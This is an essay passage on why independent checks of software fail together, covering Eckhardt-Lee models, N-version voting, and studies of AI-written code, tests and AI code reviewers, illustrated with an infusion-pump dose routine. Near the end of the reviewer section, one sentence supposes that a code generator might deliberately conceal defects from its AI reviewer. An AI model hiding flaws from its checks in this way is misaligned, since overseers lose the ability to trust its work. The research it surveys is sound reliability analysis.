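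Voting among three versions still reduced the average failure rate, from 0.07% of inputs for single versions to about 0.004%. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that voting would have reduced it to about 0.0001%.

### Why separate reviewers miss the same defects

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained that programs written by people who never spoke to each other can still fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same mathematics to checks, with defects in place of inputs.

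Take one defect, and let θ be the probability that a reviewer drawn at random from a pool of similar reviewers misses it. If two reviewers from the pool work separately, both miss that defect with probability θ × θ. Averaging over all defects gives

P(both miss) = E[θ²]

where E means the average. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between defects, is E[θ²] − E[θ]². So

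P(both miss) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is the value expected under independence. The variance is zero if all defects are equally hard to find and positive otherwise. So when difficulty varies, two reviewers will on average miss more of the same defects than they would if their misses were independent, even if they work in complete isolation.

Suppose reviewers miss 80% of defects with probability 0.1 and the other 20% with probability 0.8. For every 100 defects:

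| | Easy defects | Hard defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| One reviewer misses | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Both reviewers miss | 0.8 | 12.8 | 13.6 |

Each reviewer misses 24% of defects. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same defect 5.8% of the time (0.24 × 0.24), but the true figure is 13.6%. The difference of 7.8 percentage points is the variance in the probability of a miss from one defect to another.

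When the first reviewer misses a defect, the chance that it is one of the hard ones rises from 20% to 67%, and the second reviewer misses it 57% of the time. So a second reviewer who catches 76% of all defects catches only 43% of those the first reviewer missed, and 43% is the correct catch rate for the second reviewer in the escape formula.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind is a poor remedy. A third lowers the joint miss rate to 10.3%, and it takes six to get below the 5.8% predicted for two independent reviewers. Eckhardt and Lee found something similar for systems in which several versions of a program vote on the output. With a pattern of difficulty they thought plausible, a system needed seventeen versions to reach a failure probability below one in a billion, whereas five would have been enough if the versions failed independently.

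Voting can also make hard cases worse. When more than half of a population of programs would fail on some input, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely. Similarly, if the pump manufacturer used three AI reviewers and blocked a change only when at least two objected, hard defects would get through 90% of the time instead of 80%. If one objection is enough to block a change, an extra reviewer can't let more defects through, although false alarms will probably increase.

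These results are averages over many possible pairs of reviewers, so a particular pair may overlap less by chance. Eckhardt and Lee also stress that a low failure rate is not evidence of independence. Excellent reviewers who share a blind spot rarely miss anything, but they tend to miss the same things.

### Checks that find different defects hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that everyone comes from one pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams to use different methods, so that what is hard for one may be easy for another. For two checks A and B, the result becomes

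P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if defects that are hard for check A to catch tend to be hard for check B too. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which happens if defects that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. The joint miss rate is then lower than independence predicts.

Suppose the manufacturer replaces the second reviewer with a tool that feeds the code many unusual inputs. The tool misses 27.5% of the defects that reviewers find easy but only 10% of those they find hard. Overall it misses 24%, the same as a reviewer. Of the 8 easy and 16 hard defects that the first reviewer misses, the tool misses 2.2 and 1.6, so the joint miss rate is 3.8%, compared with 13.6% with two reviewers. Even if the tool missed half of the easy defects, and therefore 42% of all defects, the joint miss rate would be 5.6%, so the tool would still be a far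 better second check than another reviewer.

Littlewood and colleagues tried the idea on data from an experiment on railway signalling software. Students looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs, 27 of them by reading the code and 36 by running tests. One fault escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers, while another escaped 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers. From such figures they calculated what two rounds of checking would miss:

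| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code twice | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Testing twice | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| Reading once and testing once | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| Reading once and testing once, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

On the second program, the mixture did better than it would have if the two methods were independent. On the first, the covariance was slightly positive, but the mixture still beat two rounds of either method. Each program had only eight faults, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the comparison is still useful because the manufacturer usually has to choose between a second round of the same check and a first round of a different one. Littlewood and colleagues also proved that if two rounds of reading and two rounds of testing would be equally effective, one round of each is always better than two of either.

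To get this benefit, a pipeline needs checks whose methods differ in ways that affect what they miss. Using a different supplier or reporting line may not change what a check misses. The checks must also not influence each other. If the second reviewer reads the first one's approval and checks less carefully, the multiplication fails even for a single defect. Someone must also record which defects each check missed from the same set. Planted defects can supply this data if they resemble real ones. Most companies in LeadDev's survey don't track the defects that escape, so they can only guess at the covariance.

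A manufacturer can't know in advance which individual defects its next program will contain, so it would help to count defects by kind. In the railway data, 70% of the readers and 29% of the testers missed faults in one kind of track-labelling code, while 33% of the readers and 55% of the testers missed the remaining faults. A team that expects more faults of one kind can put more effort into the check that is better at finding them.

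Littlewood and colleagues thought negative covariance more plausible for two checks in a real project than for two versions of a program. In *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012) call it "a moot point" whether versions can reach it. They add that independence is a single point on a range from never failing together to always failing together, so it makes little sense to be confident that two systems sit exactly there. An assessor might more reasonably be 90% confident that the systems do no worse than independence.

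Even 10% doubt about a claimed failure rate can make the worst case much higher. Suppose two shutdown systems each fail once in a thousand demands, and either one can make the plant safe. If they fail independently, both fail together once in a million demands. If the assessor has 10% doubt that the pair does at least that well, the worst case consistent with that belief is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher. After 2,000 demands without a failure, the worst case falls to about one in fifty thousand. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

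### Four pairs that look independent

Checks that fail together often have a *common cause*, a shared source of error such as an ambiguous specification. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives an example from aviation. The parts of Airbus flight controls that use diverse software have apparently had no critical failure. But in 2008 an A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data, and that algorithm had no diverse backup. Two diverse programs can both go wrong if they rely on the same bad sensor reading, and so can two checks in a software pipeline if they rely on the same faulty specification or explanation.

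Two reviewers from different firms can still miss the same defects if they use the same checklist, because whatever it leaves out is a common cause of failure. The pump's checklist might ask whether every input has an upper limit and whether every limit has a unit. The flow limit has both, so both reviewers pass it. The checklist may well help them catch the defects it covers, so removing it could do more harm than good. It would be better to give one reviewer a different task, such as listing the ways a patient could receive too much drug and tracing each one back to the code.

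Two AI models working from the same specification can share its errors even if they come from rival companies. If both write the dose-limiting routine, both will repeat the specification's error and cap the flow, and their outputs will agree perfectly. Advocates of N-version programming once proposed testing programs this way, treating an output as correct whenever two versions agreed. The models may also have learned from much of the same published code. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents and again found more coincident failures than independence predicts. Even a perfect specification would leave other common causes, since the students in 1986 shared faults that the specification had not caused.

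Reading the code can both hurt and help a tester. The tester absorbs the author's picture of the problem, which can become a common cause of errors in the code and the tests. The routine has one branch for requests above the limit and one for everything else, so the tester writes a test for each branch and never tries not-a-number. Worse, the tester may run the code and record its output as the expected value. On the other hand, a tester who notices a division earlier in the program may wonder what happens when it divides by zero. A sensible compromise is to use the code when choosing inputs and take the expected outputs from the requirement. Knight and Leveson suspected that people who write test data are prone to the same errors as programmers, whether or not they have seen the program, so even this compromise may offer limited protection.

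The last pair is the author, who has checked the work before submitting it, and a reviewer who reads the author's explanation first. Here the common cause is the author's reasoning. For the pump, the author might write, "The routine returns the smaller of the request and the limit, so the patient can never receive more than the maximum dose." The first half is true for ordinary inputs, but the second doesn't follow from it, because the limit is a flow rate. A reviewer who has just read that sentence will probably check only that the code returns the smaller number. The reviewer needs to know what the change is for, but can get that from the original requirement. If the reviewer lists what could go wrong before reading the explanation, which takes only a few minutes, any differences between the list and the explanation show where to look harder.

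## How often AI-written code, tests and reviews fail together

A manufacturer can buy AI systems from several competing companies and have them produce as many versions, tests and reviews of a routine as it will pay for. How much confidence the extra ones add depends on how often they fail together. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure this fairly well for code, less well for tests and hardly at all for reviews.

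### Forty-eight programs and one wrong circle

Ron and colleagues gave five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) the original missile-launch specification from the 1986 experiment, along with 15 worked examples and a routine for comparing rounded numbers, but no suggestions about algorithms. The systems ran 23 models between them, and each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, for a total of 69 attempts. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and 48 did. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 didn't deliver the required program, 5 crashed immediately and only 4 gave a wrong answer.

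The 48 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. Of these programs, 27 never failed, and the worst was right about 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would predict 115 such inputs.

Most of the overlap came from two of the specification's fifteen conditions, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many of the agents' programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same unless the triangle has an angle of more than 90 degrees, so the shortcut often works. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) form a very flat triangle. A circle of radius 5 contains them, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the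 permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the shortcut reports that they don't.

This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several vendors' agents. So many models may have used the formula for a circle through three points because it is in any geometry textbook. A smaller shared problem arose because the specification did not define how to measure an angle. Two ways of measuring it are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when a program allows for rounding, much like the cosine error in 1986.

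Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The share that never failed rose from 56% of programs to 68% of groups. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst groups on 419.

The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs getting the same 419 inputs wrong. In that case, 5,406 of the groups of three would contain at least two of those programs, and the wrong answer would win the vote on all 419 inputs in each of them. The average across all groups would be 131 failures, which matches the reported figure. So voting removed almost every failure peculiar to one program, including about 10,000 from the worst one, but it removed none of the failures from the circle error where two of the three voters shared it.

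Adding more programs to each vote would barely have helped. With five programs in a group instead of three, the share of groups in which most programs have the circle error would fall only from 31% to 27%. A single test with a flat triangle would have exposed the error in every program that had it.

The drop from 387 to 131 also makes voting look better than it was, because one bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures. Voting in threes cut the average failure rate about nineteenfold among the students' programs in 1986, but only threefold among the agents' programs. Both experiments used one specification. Ron and colleagues also ran each combination of agent, model and language only once, so another run could give quite different counts.

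### What voting gained on 224 contest problems

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming contest problems in five languages, with three prompt styles and five attempts at each combination. This produced 900 programs per problem. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and compared the rest in pairs.

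If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ out of T tests and their failures are independent, they will both fail F₁ × F₂ / T tests on average, or 1.2 tests if they fail 3 and 4 out of 10. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected if their failures were independent, as did 72% on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows.

Nogueira and colleagues then calculated how much of the possible benefit of voting survived this overlap:

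share of gain realised = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single)

Here R_single is the average reliability of the individual programs, R_vote is the reliability of their majority vote, and R_independent is what the vote's reliability would be if the programs failed independently. On a scale where 1 means passing every test on every problem, average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Voting achieved 0.43 of the gain expected from independent failures with three programs and 0.44 with five, so five independent programs would have reached roughly 0.95. When all the programs came from the same model, the share was 0.27 with three programs and 0.24 with five.

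Counting distinct failure patterns can make faulty programs look more diverse than they are. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. Those programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values in it were arranged.

In both studies, programs from different models shared far more failures than expected by chance. Voting still helped on average, but it did not always beat one good program. None of the Codex programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment failed on any of the million inputs. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, the most reliable pair of models scored 0.97, while the better of the two scored 0.98 alone. But manufacturers usually can't tell in advance which model will do best on their code, so voting gives some protection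 against a bad choice.

The second set of results comes from contest problems, which limits how far it applies elsewhere. Each problem has a precise specification and one correct answer, so the experiment excludes the ambiguity that makes real programs fail together. Nogueira and colleagues reasonably call this a best case for independence. However, the kinds of fault are also peculiar to contests. On one problem, 254 programs shared a method that was too slow for large inputs, and 209 of them came from just four models. A ten-line dose-limiting routine is unlikely to be too slow, so its shared faults would be of other kinds, and these figures don't show how common those would be.

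Nogueira and colleagues' results also depend on their choice of problems, which were all of middling difficulty. They left out the largest frontier models. They also assumed in their calculation that all tests are equally hard to pass, so some of the overlap they found reflects hard tests rather than a common origin. The overlap reduces the benefit of voting whatever its cause.

### Tests that confirm the defect

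Few manufacturers will run three versions of a dose-limiting routine side by side. The usual check on AI-written code is a test suite, often written by the same AI system. A test can miss a defect because its input doesn't trigger the defect or its expected output is wrong.

Suppose the AI reads the pump's code and writes a test for a request whose value is not-a-number (NaN). It works out that the routine returns NaN and records that as the expected result. The test will pass until somebody fixes the defect. It will then fail, wrongly suggesting that the fix broke the code.

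Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often AI-written tests confirm a bug instead of exposing it. They used 318 methods (short routines) from open-source Java projects, each with a real bug and a later fix. Eleven models wrote tests, two of them both with and without extended reasoning, making thirteen setups. Zhao and colleagues ran every test on both the buggy and the fixed version. A test confirms the bug if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the fixed one, and exposes the bug if it does the opposite.

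When the models saw the buggy code, 3.84% of their tests treated the bug as correct behavior, compared with 0.46% when they saw the fixed code. These percentages are small because most tests never trigger the bug. Among tests that passed on one version and failed on the other, 57% treated the bug as correct when the models had seen the buggy code, compared with 5% when they had seen the fixed code.

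Stronger models gave no protection against confirming bugs. The setups that exposed the most bugs when working from fixed code also tended to confirm the most when working from buggy code (the correlation between the two shares was 0.72). This makes some sense, because a model that is good at working out what code does can do the same for buggy code.

A different supplier's model may be misled in the same way. Zhao and colleagues measured the probability that three openly available models assigned to tests written by other developers' models. When DeepSeek-V3 was given the buggy code instead of the fixed code, tests that confirmed the buggy behaviour as correct became about 10% more probable per token (a word or piece of a word), and tests that exposed the bug became less probable. The other two models shifted in the same directions.

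As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues gave the test writer only a short description of what the method was probably meant to do, without the code. A model first read the method and wrote this description, with a warning that the code might be wrong. The table gives averages for each setup.

| What the test writer saw | Tests confirming the bug | Tests exposing the bug | Methods with the bug exposed, out of 318 |
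|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 138 | 104 | 45 |
| Buggy code and description | 146 | 122 | 52 |
| Description only | 113 | 187 | 73 |
| Neither | 64 | 95 | 55 |

The description helped much less when the test writer could also see the buggy code. Even a test writer that saw neither the description nor the code exposed the bug in more methods than one that saw the buggy code. This is a concern for coding agents, which often write code and its tests in the same session.

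With only the description, 38% of the tests that distinguished the two versions still confirmed the buggy behaviour as correct, partly because the description came from the buggy code. For the pump, a good description might well specify that the routine must always return an ordinary number, which would expose the not-a-number defect. It would not include concentration, because nothing in the code refers to it, so somebody still has to take the expected results from the original requirement.

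Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, studied a pipeline in which AI wrote both the code and the tests. Five models, most of them small or inexpensive, produced 233,300 programs for standard Python exercises, of which 73,785 were faulty. For each model, they kept only the hardest fault per task, which left 6,066. In their terms, a test *triggers* a fault when its input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one, and *detects* the fault when the test also fails.

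The AI-written tests triggered between 32% and 62% of these hard faults, depending on the set of exercises, but detected only 3% to 8%. In most cases where a test triggered a fault, therefore, it accepted the wrong output as correct. Hamidi and colleagues also picked smaller suites that reached the same coverage (the share of the code's statements or branches that the tests execute) as the full set. Those suites triggered about a third of the faults and detected 1% to 2%. A manufacturer that judged these suites by their high coverage would have greatly overestimated their ability to detect such faults.

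These catch rates don't apply to AI-written tests in general, because Hamidi and colleagues chose faults that fewer than a quarter of their tests could trigger, and some of the programs came from prompts that researchers had deliberately made vague or incomplete. But hard faults matter most for escapes, because they get past the easy tests.

Hiding the code also helped a little here. When a model wrote new expected outputs from the task description alone, detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and from 1% to 28.6% in the best case. The improvement appeared only in suites chosen by mutation testing, a technique that plants small artificial faults in the code and keeps the tests that detect them. This is puzzling because better expected outputs should help any suite that triggers a fault.

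AI-written tests can also do very well. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests from a model with access to relevant project material detected 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while the human-written tests detected 17.2%. The experiment covered tests written when someone fixes a bug, and the human tests were general-purpose. The result suggests that a model can write good tests when it has the right context, but it doesn't show that the model would have found the same bugs in code it had just written.

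### Reviewers that share a model with the author

An AI reviewer could make up for weak tests if it caught problems that the tests missed. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), the most informative account from a developer, describes the reviewer OpenAI built for Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer and the code generator are the same underlying model with different tasks. In October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and in December it was reading every pull request inside the company.

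The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues take the small difference as a sign that the reviewer is about as effective on its own model's work as on human work.

That conclusion needs some care, because the figures cover only the comments the reviewer made. A defect that both the generator and the reviewer overlook produces no comment to count. A reviewer could therefore score 46% on Codex's code and 53% on human code while missing many more defects in Codex's code. The 64% of pull requests without a comment include both correct code and code with defects the reviewer missed, in unknown proportions.

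OpenAI also chose to let the reviewer miss some defects. *Precision* is the share of a reviewer's comments that are right, and *recall* is the share of real problems it comments on, which is another name for its catch rate. Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall for higher precision, because engineers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They wanted comments that maximise

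P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct review comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. A comment is then worth making if it has at least a 37.5% chance of being right. For the pump, a missed defect could injure a patient. If preventing that is worth 10,000 minutes, the threshold falls to 0.3%. A reviewer tuned for ordinary software would leave out most of the suspicions that the pump's manufacturer would want to see. OpenAI lets users adjust the balance between missed defects and false alarms with written instructions, and the manufacturer should do so.

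Trębacz and colleagues also tested recall directly, on problems that people had already confirmed in OpenAI's own code. The reviewer found a larger share of the known problems in human-written code than in Codex's code. When it was given less compute, its recall fell faster on Codex's code. A company that saves money with cheap, quick reviews would therefore lose more recall on AI-written code than on human-written code.

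This may be a sign of shared blind spots, or Codex's remaining mistakes may be subtler. The test can't separate these explanations. It probably understates any shared blind spots because it includes only problems that an earlier review model had flagged and people had confirmed, which leaves out defects that both models overlook.

OpenAI has since given AI review more authority. Every engineer's pull request now goes through an AI security review that can block it without human intervention, according to Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026), a September summary of reporting by The New Stack. Thibault Sottiaux, an engineering lead at OpenAI who co-wrote the 2025 account, argues that this frees people for planning and design. Cloudflare says its internal system, in which several specialised AI reviewers report to a coordinating agent, approves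 clean code and blocks changes with serious problems.

Blocking ensures that somebody deals with the defects the reviewer reports, but has no effect on those it misses. Automatic approval is riskier because a change can go ahead when the reviewer reports nothing, and a reviewer tuned for precision leaves many defects unreported.

When AI reviews AI-written code in public projects, the reviewer is usually the same product that wrote the code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 248,641 pull requests on GitHub that were written by one identifiable AI product and reviewed by at least one. In 84% of them, the same product did both. Most of these came from GitHub's Copilot, which reviewed 96% of the Copilot pull requests in the sample. The data cover only AI reviews, so people may also have reviewed some of these changes.

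Three of the four reviewers that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could compare made 58% to 65% more comments on average on their own product's pull requests than on other products', so there is no sign that they were more lenient with their own product's code. But a small number of pull requests with very many comments accounted for most of the gap, and the two groups of pull requests differed in size, language and project. The number of defects in the code is also unknown, so the comment counts can't show how many the reviewers missed.

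Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also cite earlier research in which language models, acting as judges, favoured text that resembled their own. This *self-preference* differs from a shared blind spot, which makes a reviewer miss the defect entirely. A reviewer with self-preference may notice something odd but still rate the code too highly because its style is familiar. Hiding the author's identity and changing the code's names and formatting might reduce self-preference, but wouldn't help with a blind spot.

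A proposed experiment would settle much of this question by planting known defects in realistic pull requests and comparing how many an AI reviewer finds when it uses the same model that wrote the code, a related model, or an unrelated one. A manufacturer could run a small version on its own code with some review time. The results would apply only to unintentional mistakes, and the real catch rate could be much lower if a generator deliberately concealed defects from its reviewer.

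### Which differences reduce shared failure

The two experiments on code allow a rough comparison of what a team gains by varying the model, the language or the prompt. For Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, the table gives the share of the possible gain that three voting programs achieved. For Ron and colleagues' experiment, it takes the pairs in which both programs failed at least once and gives the share that failed on exactly the same inputs.

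| What varies | Gain realised if the same | Gain realised if different | Identical failures if the same | Identical failures if different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (Nogueira) or agent system (Ron) | 0.27 | 0.44 | 65% | 55% |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 63% | 55% |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | not measured | not measured |

Changing the model reduces shared failures most, and changing the prompt makes almost no difference. The gains can't be added together, because programs counted as "the same language" could still come from different models. A team that already uses different models may therefore gain little more from a second language. Since prompts matter so little, several AI reviewers that run on one model with different instructions may make many of the same mistakes, though the figures for prompts come from writing code, not reviewing it.

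The choice of the other model also matters. Of the model pairs, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash overlapped the least, and groups drawn from those two realised 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. Pairs of weak models did much worse, and for one such pair, voting with five programs was worse than using a single program. The best of many pairs will look somewhat better than it is, so a manufacturer should retest a promising pair on its own code.

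A clearer specification prevents only the failures that the specification causes. If the circle error accounts for 419 of the 429 coincident failures in Ron and colleagues' experiment, clearing up the ambiguity about angles would have prevented at most 10. But that specification had been used for decades. The pump's specification is new, and its error would affect every program and test written from it, so correcting one sentence could prevent more coincident failures than adding several models.

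Changing the information a check uses has a larger measured effect on tests than changing the model has on code. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, giving the same models a description instead of the buggy code raised the number of methods in which tests exposed a bug from 45 to 73, an increase of about 60%. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer caught more critical problems, with fewer false alarms, when it could run code and search the whole project instead of reading only the changed lines.

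There is less evidence on combining different methods, such as an AI reviewer with a tool that tries thousands of unusual inputs. The study of students who checked railway software shows that reading and testing can miss quite different faults, but this may not apply to AI. The case for combining methods is still strong for errors like the wrong circle, because a tool that compares the output with a simple geometric rule doesn't depend on which formula a model has learned.

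For the pump, the assessor had 95% confidence from the tests and 80% from the review, and combined them to get 99% by assuming they fail independently. If AI systems wrote the tests and did the review, and the second check added only 0.44 of the gain expected under independence, confidence would be 96.8%, leaving 3.2% doubt instead of 1%. At the same-model figure of 0.27, the doubt would be 3.9%. These shares come from programs that vote, so a reviewer and a test suite may overlap more or less. The 1% figure is too optimistic to give a regulator until the manufacturer has measured the overlap on planted defects.

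## What a human check establishes

A manufacturer worried that AI reviewers share the author's blind spots can ask a person to check the pump's routine instead. The release record will then list the routine as human-checked, whether an engineer spent an afternoon reviewing the code or someone approved it in a few seconds.

### Five meanings of "human-checked"

A person may have *approved* the change, meaning only that someone with the authority to accept it did so. They may have *read* the code line by line, or *run* it and looked at the results. They may have *understood* it well enough to predict its output for any input. Or they may have *derived the answer again*, working out from the requirement what the routine should do before seeing what the AI wrote. These checks have different chances of exposing the pump's two defects:

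| What the person did | Not-a-number passes through | Flow cap instead of dose cap |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | Misses it | Misses it |
| Read the code | Catches it if the reader knows how computers compare not-a-number | Misses it unless the reader wonders about concentration |
| Ran the code | Catches it only by trying that input | Misses it, because the routine has no input for concentration |
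| Understood the code | Catches it | Misses it if the understanding stops at the specification |
| Derived the answer again | Misses it if the person tries only ordinary numbers | Catches it with a stronger bag |

To derive the answer again, an engineer divides the maximum dose of 5 mg per hour by the bag's concentration of 2 mg/mL to get a maximum flow of 2.5 mL per hour. The engineer then enters a request for 8 mL per hour, and the routine returns 5 instead of 2.5. This check takes a minute or two and exposes an error that a week of reading the code against its specification might miss. But the engineer has to start from the requirement, because starting from the AI's specification would produce the same flow cap as the code. The check also can't reveal a mistake in the requirement itself, such as leaving "per hour" vague.

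Reading code and running it also catch different defects. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of AI-assisted development, some defects did not show up when the code ran, and only participants who had set aside time to read the code caught them. One participant described forgoing a careful review because of a confidently worded summary. The many respondents to the LeadDev survey who grasp only the intent of AI-written code fall somewhere between reading the code and understanding it.

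### How many defects people catch

The escape formula requires a catch rate for each check. The most quoted rate for human checks comes from 2008 research by Capers Jones, cited in LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026), in which formal inspections found 60–65% of latent defects, compared with around 30% for most forms of testing. A formal inspection is a meeting in which people with assigned roles go through the code together. Most code review today is one or two people reading a change on a screen when they have time, so I expect its catch rate to be lower.

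In a more recent experiment, reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 issues in twelve small Java and Python programs and had 29 professional developers review them. In the median review done without AI help, the developer found 50% of the planted issues. The programs ranged from 75 to 528 lines and needed no specialist knowledge, so a reviewer facing a large change to unfamiliar medical software might well do worse.

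Most of those planted issues were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code or a misleading comment, because reviewers mostly find problems of that kind. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier classification in which only 15% of the changes resulting from code review were functional. A review of the pump's code could therefore contain many sensible comments but none about how much drug the patient gets.

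People seem to be worse at rejecting a wrong specification than at accepting a right one. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are short statements in code about what must be true of a result. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. They were about equally confident in both cases, at around 4 out of 5.

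In one task, a function returned the elements that two lists had in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion looked plausible but rejected valid results when the first list contained a repeated element. Only 10% of the participants who saw it noticed the error.

These rates make it possible to estimate what an approval is worth. If c is an assessor's confidence before the check, then

confidence after approval = 0.74c ÷ (0.74c + 0.51(1 − c))

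where 0.51 is the share of incorrect assertions that people accepted. The pump's assessor had 0.90 confidence in the specification. If that was the figure before anyone read it, approval by a reader with these rates would raise it only to 0.93. If the reader rejected 90% of wrong specifications instead of 49%, the same approval would raise it to 0.985.

The experiment used small textbook functions and assertions from two old models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. It had no human-written assertions for comparison, so it doesn't show that people are more lenient with AI. People may find it harder to reject a wrong statement than to confirm a right one, whoever wrote it. Participants who correctly rejected an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who wrongly accepted one took 97. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experienced programmers did better.

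AI-written explanations did not help overall, even when they were accurate. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, people's accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% without an explanation, while their average confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant compared with accurate explanations, but not compared with no explanation. An example of an incomplete explanation is "Returns the smaller of the request and the limit", which omits what happens with not-a-number values.

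Overconfidence may also affect people who write code with AI help. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which such people tended to write less secure code while feeling more confident about it. In the paper's own pilot, by contrast, two of 16 unaided repairs passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and none of the 16 AI-assisted repairs did. Only eight PhD students took part, far too few to settle whether AI help makes code less secure.

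### Do people check AI-written code differently?

Khojah and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed Python code. People had written all of it, but some was labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% where it was more complex, but their eye movements were no more thorough. Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many of the planted faults participants noticed, so the extra time may have achieved nothing.

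Labelling code as AI-written can also make reviewers too suspicious of it. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals pairs of security fixes, all written by AI. After participants chose one fix from each pair, the researchers told them, falsely, that a person had written one and an AI the other. Most ignored this, but some switched to the fix they now thought a person had written.

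Evidence from real projects is mixed on whether reviewers take extra care with AI-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which analyses 278,790 review conversations, reports that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. But *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) reports that AI agents' pull requests contained nearly twice as much redundancy as people's, yet drew fewer negative reactions from reviewers. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) reports that people finish reviewing AI-written changes sooner when the description is well structured, although such changes may simply be easier.

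None of these studies measured how many defects reviewers missed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) comes closest, with data from a company that had told its engineers to double their output. If reviewers had let through more defects in AI-written changes, engineers should have had more to fix afterwards. Engineers did submit a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often after an AI-labelled change than after other changes, but they also submitted a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier overall. This is weak evidence that reviewers were no more lenient, because the data could not show which change had made a fix necessary. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still lists bias and fatigue among reviewers of AI-written changes as questions for controlled studies.

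### When an AI review comes first

*Automation bias* is the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own search or judgement. A biased reviewer may accept a false alarm. For the pump, it would be more dangerous if the reviewer stopped looking wherever the system had reported nothing.

Tufano and colleagues tested this by having developers do 24 reviews alone, 24 starting from a review by ChatGPT (using GPT-4), and 24 starting from a list of every planted issue. The developers given the list believed an AI had written it.

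ChatGPT's reviews mentioned 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers who started from these reviews finished with a median of 50%, the same as those who worked alone. If they had also found half of the issues ChatGPT missed, they would have reached about 71%.

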